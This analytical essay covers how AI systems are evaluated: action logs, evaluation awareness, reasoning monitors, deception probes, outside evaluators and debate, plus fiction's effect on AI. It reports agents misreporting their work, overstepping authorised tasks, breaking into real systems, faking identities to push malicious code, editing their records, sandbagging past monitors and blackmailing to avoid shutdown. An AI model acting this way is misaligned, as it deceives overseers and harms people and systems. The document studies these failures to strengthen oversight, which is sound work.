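Human ratings are least reliable when raters are in a hurry and have nothing to check an answer against. Evaluators can usually get better evidence. Many AI systems now write programs, browse websites and send messages, which leaves records to examine. A developer can also test a system in thousands of situations, read the notes it writes before answering, and measure the activity inside its network. This evidence can mislead too, but a system can't make it more favorable just by being likeable.

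### Records of what a system did

A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, and let it work through a task in many steps. The software around the model can log every step. When the agent finishes, it writes a summary for the user, and an evaluator can compare the summary with the log. If the agent reports that it fixed a program and that all the tests passed, the log shows whether it ran the tests, whether they passed, and whether it made them easier first.

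Evaluators can examine the log, which a warm, confident summary doesn't change, though it may persuade the user. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, a user who read that the ticket was booked had no reason to complain, but the tool's output showed that the booking had failed.

OpenAI found a mismatch of this kind in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user. OpenAI announced in late September that it had shelved the release.

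A user might well have liked this model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI had released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, but this time it acted on the tests. The results come from OpenAI itself, but it has little reason to invent faults in a product it wants to sell.

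In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a more dramatic case. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that AISI set agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using several models, and that in 10 of these runs agents went outside the limits of the test and acted on the open internet. In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer, who helps decide which changes the project accepts, to approve the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI said that the deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task" (quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026).

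The maintainer refused. Like the judge in a conversational test, the maintainer faced an agent trying to win approval, and several apparent people were vouching for the code. But the maintainer could also read the code, and its behavior did not depend on who recommended it.

These 10 runs in 122 do not show how often ordinary products behave this way. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with internet access and with some safety filters switched off. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

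Records also have weaknesses. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited some of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Evaluators therefore need a log that the agent cannot change. Even then, a log shows what an agent did more clearly than why it did it. An agent that deletes a file may be hiding something or may have made a mistake.

Evaluators can also have too much to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Three outside researchers later investigated, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote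 that the outputs of these AI agents were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An evaluator who reads only a model's summary of a log is again relying on a model's account.

### Many situations, and models that recognise a test

A trustworthy system behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, but one conversation can't show whether a system does. Evaluators test a system in many scenarios, changing one detail at a time, such as what the system stands to gain or whether it has reason to think someone will check its work. They can score each run by what the system did, for example whether it copied a file without permission, so its manner has little effect on the score.

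Evaluators need many runs to find rare faults. Suppose a system does something harmful in one task in 1,000. An evaluator who runs 100 tasks has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and needs about 3,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance. Some faults are much rarer. Help Net Security reports that when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs, it found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, or about one for every 47,000 runs.

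Running more tests helps much less if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. It will misbehave in only 0.5 per cent of tests, however many the evaluator runs.

By 2025, models had some ability to tell tests from real use, which is known as evaluation awareness. That year Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

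By February 2026 the problem had interfered with a safety assessment. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried out early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card (its report of the model's test results). Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour. But because the model remarked so often that it was being tested, Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment.

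Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often recognise an evaluation. Their benchmark includes evaluations from current system cards and conversations from real use. It measures how well each model tells the two apart and how easily models can recognise each evaluation. An evaluator could use the second measure to discount a good result on a test that almost every model recognises as a test. The researchers also adjust for differences between the models that wrote the transcripts, because otherwise a model might appear to recognise tests when it was recognising another model's style.

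A simpler method is to count the model's written remarks about being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives a grading model detailed instructions for doing this, and counts even hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about being in a "sandbox". But this method can only find awareness that the model puts into words.

Models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several joint studies with OpenAI on this and related problems. One of them, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), reports that training OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions reduced the rate of covert actions in tests from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote that they were probably in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert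 actions less common and its absence made them more common, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

Evaluators can make tests resemble real use, most directly by replaying real work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 tasks based on its employees' use of Codex, its programming agent. Evaluators can also watch without announcing it, as Nathan does in *Ex Machina*, although Caleb guesses that Nathan is still watching.

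Models can also mistake reality for a test. In one of the incidents Anthropic found, Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, but then returned to assuming it was in a simulation. AISI was unsure how far its agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Such a mistake might partly excuse the agent, but it should still concern evaluators, because a system that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real will do harm when it mistakes them for simulated ones.

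### The reasoning a model writes down

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it, usually with the help of a second model that looks for signs of trouble. The reasoning is less likely than the answer to charm anyone, because the model writes it to work out the task, not to please the user. In the traffic-light conversation that Tang and colleagues studied, for example, DeepSeek's reasoning contained an objection that its reply left out.

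This method works only while models write down the incriminating parts. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the method had become less effective for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitor noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system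 card as saying Astra's monitorability was "significantly lower" than Sol's across most output lengths.

The same overview calls Astra better aligned than Sol. In the simulation with 54,000 Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This difference is hard to interpret, because a monitor that detects a smaller share of misbehaviour also raises fewer flags. Suppose Sol misbehaved seriously 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. If Astra did so 80 times and the monitor caught only 40, flags would fall by half but serious misbehaviour by only a fifth.

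How much this matters depends on how much the flags relied on the reasoning, since a monitor can also see the model's actions. OpenAI points out that the worrying results came largely from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. I would still put more weight on the recorded actions than on the number of flags. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model besides reading its reasoning.

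Astra's design added to the concern. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers of the network several times and so can do more computation without producing text. Several experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about the example it set. They fear that if other companies take the technique further, people may no longer be able to read models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

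### Activity inside the network

Researchers can record a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of its network produces as it processes text. They can then train a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They choose the weights so that the total is high for one kind of text, such as lies, and low for another. The probe measures the model's internal state as the model writes, so a reply that sounds sincere can still score high for deception.

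Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained one probe on simple material in which the model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was told to be either honest or deceptive, and another on its replies in short role-play scenarios. They then tested whether such probes could detect more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. When set to flag only 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies, their probe caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive replies.

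An alarm from the probe has a likelihood ratio of at least 95, compared with about 1.17 for the human judges of lies in Bond and DePaulo's review. But lies may be rare, and if only 10 in every 10,000 replies are deceptive, the probe will catch nearly all of them and also flag about 100 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real. This is good enough for choosing which replies a person should read, but not for condemning a system. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought the method promising, but not yet a robust defence against deception.

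The figures may also overstate the probe's accuracy, because the researchers measured false alarms on ordinary chat. If the probe has partly learned to detect talk of wrongdoing, an honest reply about insider trading might cause a false alarm more often than an honest reply about cooking.

Researchers train a probe on examples they already know to be deceptive, but the deception they care about may look different inside the network. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a detector on a model that had learned to mislead raters through RLHF. Perhaps the model had only learned a style of answer that raters accepted, and nothing inside it resembled an intention to deceive. If so, a probe for lies would miss many misleading answers.

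Probes can also reveal evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in a model's output. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the same Llama model to distinguish tests from real use. The probes also correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model already represented those evaluations as artificial. An evaluator could use such a probe to find the most convincing scenarios and give their results more weight.

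### Evaluators from outside the company

Reasoning, activations and internal logs are usually available only to the developer, which has a conflict of interest because it earns money when it releases a model. Outside evaluators can reduce this conflict if they have enough access to find problems and lose nothing by reporting them. In February 2026, METR began a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR added that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

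In September, Anthropic promised to go further and embed independent evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. The company says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and independence, so they cannot own shares in the company they assess. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the other two requirements, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

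The six people from METR have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models' networks. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or refuse them. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Reuters had also reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

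On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

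The terms for three of these arrangements differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Staff and time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can publicly dispute them. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before using what employees say. |
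| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce will take no payment from OpenAI, will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the ban on publishing would cover a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI kept it in-house, so the public would learn about its faults only if the company chose to disclose them.

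Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

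Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do, but agrees that the terms do not meet the promise. That seems fair. Even limited access to training records and raw reasoning gives an evaluator far more to examine than a conversation does. The limits matter most when an evaluator finds no problems, because the evaluator may not have seen the right material.

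An evaluator who has no shares in the company and takes no fees from it can still have a stake in the result. Organisations that want to be invited back have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and people who share an office with its staff for months may come to like them. The staff's charm, rather than the model's, could then affect the evaluators' judgement.

### Debate as a use for persuasion

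Even an evaluator with full access may be unable to tell whether a long proof or complicated program is sound. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, giving the honest side an advantage.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea with questions about stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers over several rounds. The judge had not read the story and saw only the arguments and the passages that the debaters quoted. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story, so the judge could tell if a debater had invented one.

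After reading a debate, human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, even though the models were never told which answer was true.

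Persuasive skill affects a judge's accuracy differently when the adviser has an opponent. A lone adviser might argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. If it convinces the judge in 80 per cent of the first cases and 60 per cent of the second, the judge is right 60 per cent of the time. A more persuasive adviser might convince the judge in 90 and 80 per cent of cases, which reduces the judge's accuracy to 55 per cent. In a debate, greater skill helps both sides, so any remaining advantage must come from something else. If true claims are easier to support and false ones easier to refute, skilled debaters will use that difference better than clumsy ones.

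Experiments support the use of debate to help judges, at least for questions about texts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between humans and 74 per cent after listening to a lone human adviser. The humans were more skilled than the AI debaters also tested, and judges were more accurate with humans than with AI in debates but less accurate with lone advisers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates. The judges, also language models, became more accurate when they judged these debaters, but training lone advisers to persuade produced no such gain.

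The benefit is less clear for other tasks. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and images, with models as judges. Debate beat a lone adviser on every task, but it reliably beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy, though by less than in earlier studies.

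Some debates do not help judges at all. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people arguments for both answers to hard reading questions, followed by a round of rebuttals. These people did no better than those who saw no arguments. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one small model give a true answer and another defend a falsehood, and neither could reply to the other. The model acting as judge often chose the falsehood, and was often confident about it. An opposing argument does little to protect a judge from a persuasive falsehood when the debaters cannot reply to each other.

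A dishonest debater might also build an argument so long that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. The judge then sees a confident argument met only by a vague objection. For debate to work, the honest debater must be able to point to something small enough for the judge to check, as debaters could with marked quotations in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

Winning a debate is evidence that a model's answer is correct, but not that the model is trustworthy. The experimenters told half of the debaters to defend a falsehood, and doing this well gives no reason to trust a model more. An evaluator could still use a debate to investigate a system's behaviour. One model could argue that a log shows sabotage and another that it shows an honest mistake, with both quoting lines that the evaluator can look up. But if both models are copies of the system under investigation,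 they may share the fault that the evaluator is looking for, and neither may point it out.

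## Does fiction shape what people expect of AI?

Most people have seen a film about AI, but few will ever read an agent's log or an evaluator's report. Fiction could just supply the images people use when they talk about AI, or it could also change what they believe. It could also change what developers build.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Books, speeches and research papers show which images people use. Surveys can show whether people who watch a lot of science fiction hold different views of AI, although the films may not be the reason. To find out whether a film changes people's minds, researchers have to run an experiment and choose at random who watches it.

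### The images people use

In 2018 the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based at Cambridge, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a study of stories about AI that draws on four workshops held between May 2017 and May 2018. It discusses how fictional machines usually have bodies, how stories about them tend to be extreme, and how little the stories have to do with real technology.

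The Royal Society's press release *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts aggressive Western machines such as the Terminator with Japanese ones such as Doraemon, a plump robot cat. It also criticises films such as *Ex Machina* for sexualising AI.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who worked on the project, examined 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

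| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: they lose their identity |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: AI gives people power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Each pair links a hope to the fear it can become when people lose control of the machine. *Her* is mainly about gratification and alienation, and *Ex Machina* about dominance and uprising. A catalogue like this shows which ideas are in circulation, but not how many people know each one or what they think of it.

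*Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) reviews how researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) refer to science fiction. It quotes a paper in which participants gave their impressions of the term "AI", and most of them described watching science fiction films. This is fairly direct evidence that people get their images of AI from films. But someone who mentions a film may only want a quick answer to an unfamiliar question, and may not expect anything in the film to happen.

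### What viewers believe

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan asked a nationally representative sample of just over 1,000 people in the United Kingdom what AI was and how they felt about eight common ideas of what it might bring, four hopeful and four frightening. Forty-two per cent gave a plausible definition of AI, while 25 per cent thought it meant robots. Only two of the ideas, that AI would make life easier and that it would help people live longer, caused more excitement than concern. The other two hopeful ideas caused more concern than excitement.

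The survey measured how people felt about the ideas but not where they had learned them, so it cannot show that films caused these worries. The best-known ideas were about automation, which people also hear about at work and in the news.

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites two surveys that asked about films. In one, 58 per cent of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. That figure is weak evidence about fiction, because it also covers documentaries, news programmes and friends' posts online. In the other, which CBS News ran in 2016, only 19 per cent had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

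Non-viewers are so few that comparing them with viewers is hard. People who have seen none of the famous films about robots probably also differ from viewers in age and interests. Viewers also see other material about AI, and not all of it is gloomy. The same study cites an analysis of newspaper articles, mainly from the *New York Times*, which found that coverage of AI had generally been more optimistic than pessimistic.

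*My Boss the Computer* (2021) lists *Ex Machina* among works that it says have influenced public opinion, but it also cites evidence against such influence. In a 2007 study of nearly 500 people, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that Americans were the most positive about robots, and that Japanese and Mexican participants were more negative. The sample was small for an international comparison, and countries differ in much besides their films. Still, if national stories determined attitudes, we would expect people in Japan, the home of the friendly Doraemon, to be fonder of robots than people in the United States, the home of the Terminator.

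The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to a direct test in 2018, when they surveyed Americans about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. This correlation does not show that the films changed their views, because people who already distrust these machines may enjoy films that portray them as dangerous. But the correlation disappeared among participants who were reminded of science fiction films before being asked for their opinions. Perhaps the reminder led them to discount ideas they had picked up from films, in which case films may influence people most when they have forgotten where an idea came from.

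Experiments have also tested some features that film-makers give to machines. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes a study in which Harris and Anthis varied 11 features of an AI and asked whether harming it would be wrong. A humanlike body and sociable behaviour, such as expressing and recognising emotions, made the most difference to people's answers. Ava has both, so it is unsurprising that many viewers take her side. The study doesn't show whether their sympathy for Ava carries over to real systems, most of which have no body.

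Researchers could test whether a film changes views of AI by randomly assigning people to watch either *Ex Machina* or a film about something else, and asking for their views on AI before the film, just after it and a month later. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a similar design to study how articles describe AI. Its participants gave their views before and after reading a randomly assigned briefing packet. Asking again after a month would help show whether a film's effect lasts. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of political conversations had gone within months. Without experiments like this, any figure for how far a film changes its viewers' beliefs is a guess.

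### What *Ex Machina* leads viewers to expect

Someone who knew AI only from *Ex Machina* would expect it to have a body, and probably a young woman's. Film-makers have a practical reason to give AI a body, since an actor is more interesting to watch than a text box. The expectation is partly right, because companies have often given their voice assistants female voices and some are building humanoid robots. But it could lead people to watch for manipulation by humanlike machines and miss it in text. The AI that changed political opinions more than elite debaters did sent only typed messages.

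The same viewer would expect one person to settle the matter in a week of interviews. In practice, evaluators run thousands of tasks, several teams look at different risks, and testing continues after release. Pre-release tests can miss problems, as when the flattering version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's standard tests. Someone who expects a single decisive test may also read too much into news that a model has passed the Turing test.

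Nathan treats Ava's deception as proof that she is a true AI, and viewers may likewise take a machine's lies as a sign of a mind. But the small model in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues learned to lie because lying earned better ratings. The same assumption can also lead someone who is sure that a chatbot has no mind to conclude, wrongly, that it cannot deceive them.

In *Ex Machina* and *2001*, the danger becomes obvious when the machine kills someone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes much less dramatic misbehaviour by Claude. In some cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also exploited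 a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, but Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed earlier in the year. Those break-ins, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, show that dramatic incidents happen. But an evaluator who watches only for a dramatic betrayal will overlook a form that an agent shouldn't have submitted. The audience of *Ex Machina* learns by the end that Ava was willing to abandon Caleb, but a user may never discover that a chatbot has flattered or misinformed them.

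### How a story can help

Fiction can make a risk easy to understand before anyone can measure it. When *Ex Machina* came out, no chatbot could have charmed a programmer for a week, and the large experiments on persuasion by language models were about a decade away. Viewers could still see how a test goes wrong when the machine gains by winning over its judge. Making the same point with likelihood ratios takes several steps. Many viewers also grow fond of Ava and are shocked when she leaves Caleb locked in, and having made his mistake themselves may teach them more than a warning would.

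A story cannot show how likely such a failure is, because the writer decides what happens. Garland could have had Caleb report everything to Nathan and go home. But researchers can treat a story as a hypothesis and test it. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes experiments that simulate a future technology, assign participants to different versions of it, and measure their attitudes and behaviour.

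An experiment based on *Ex Machina* could let some judges release a system from its restrictions and let others only write a report. Researchers could then see whether the power to release the system made the judges' reports less honest, as it did Caleb's. Rahwan and colleagues admit that studies of this kind face serious threats to validity. For example, people may be quicker to release the system if they know that nothing real is at stake. Rahwan's team suggests limiting the kinds of technology that researchers simulate and using more immersive methods.

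### The "Sky" voice and other borrowings

The best-known link between a film and an AI product is between *Her* and ChatGPT. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could laugh, change its tone and hold a spoken conversation. One of its voices, Sky, reminded many listeners of Samantha, the AI that Scarlett Johansson voices in the film. Sam Altman posted the single word "her" the same day.

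OpenAI withdrew Sky about a week later. Johansson then said that Altman had asked her to voice the system in September 2023 and that she had refused. She said he contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson, and that it had never meant the voice to resemble Johansson's. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had hired the actress months before Altman contacted Johansson, and that its casting notice had not asked for a voice like Johansson's.

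Altman's post shows that he was happy for people to associate the product with *Her*, but it is much weaker evidence that the film changed what OpenAI built. Apple released its talking assistant, Siri, two years before *Her*, and speech is useful to anyone who is driving or cannot see a screen. Altman's attempt to hire the film's star, Johansson, is better evidence, but OpenAI says it had already cast Sky by then. *Her* may have influenced the voice's presentation more than its design.

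The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) argues for the older claim that fiction influences researchers. One of its examples is a US Navy report that refers to Asimov's laws of robotics. In the HCI review, 10 of the 52 relevant papers dealt with robots, software agents, AI and similar subjects. Such references show that researchers know the stories, but not that they would have built anything different without them.

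The Garland test is a clearer case of fiction influencing research, although Garland had himself drawn on Shanahan's work.

### Stories in the training data

Fiction might also influence AI directly, because language models learn from text that includes novels, plot summaries and arguments about dangerous machines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a model might learn from such text that powerful AI systems tend to misbehave, and then behave that way itself. It suggests filtering out "AI doom" material, though this could make models less capable and less useful for safety research.

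In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 read in a fictional company's emails that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials. Anthropic believes the source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*.

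In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model most likely got its expectations about AI from science fiction. They trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. This shows that new stories and documents can improve a model's behaviour, but not that old stories caused the problem, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

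In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly. They trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Some models received extra articles, stories and other documents, making up about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI behaved either badly or well. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. The table gives the share of bad choices.

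| Text about AI in the training data | Situations that the extra documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI from the training data helped, which suggests that ordinary writing on the subject does some harm. But the filter removed news and research along with fiction, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from stories. Adding documents about bad behaviour had only a small effect, which did not last. After all the models had received the same further training as assistants, the model trained on these documents made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues also tried long stories about admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with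 a loyal AI companion, but these worked far less well than short documents about specific situations.

Later training can override the effect in larger models too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents about bad behaviour made a model similar to o4-mini behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but this tended to disappear once OpenAI had trained the model to reason. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model to assign trading ships according to a charter of fair rules, and it did so 90 per cent of the time. When they changed 2 per cent of the later training examples to favour profit, this fell to 13 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through further training.

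Experiments provide good evidence that text about AI can change a model's behaviour, but there is only weak evidence that existing novels and films explain what any current model does. Filtering out stories about evil machines might not be enough, because a model can also pick up traits from human characters. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which a user insulted it, compared with less than 1 per cent when it was trained on stories without sabotage. It never did so when the user stayed polite, so a test with only polite users would have missed the behaviour.
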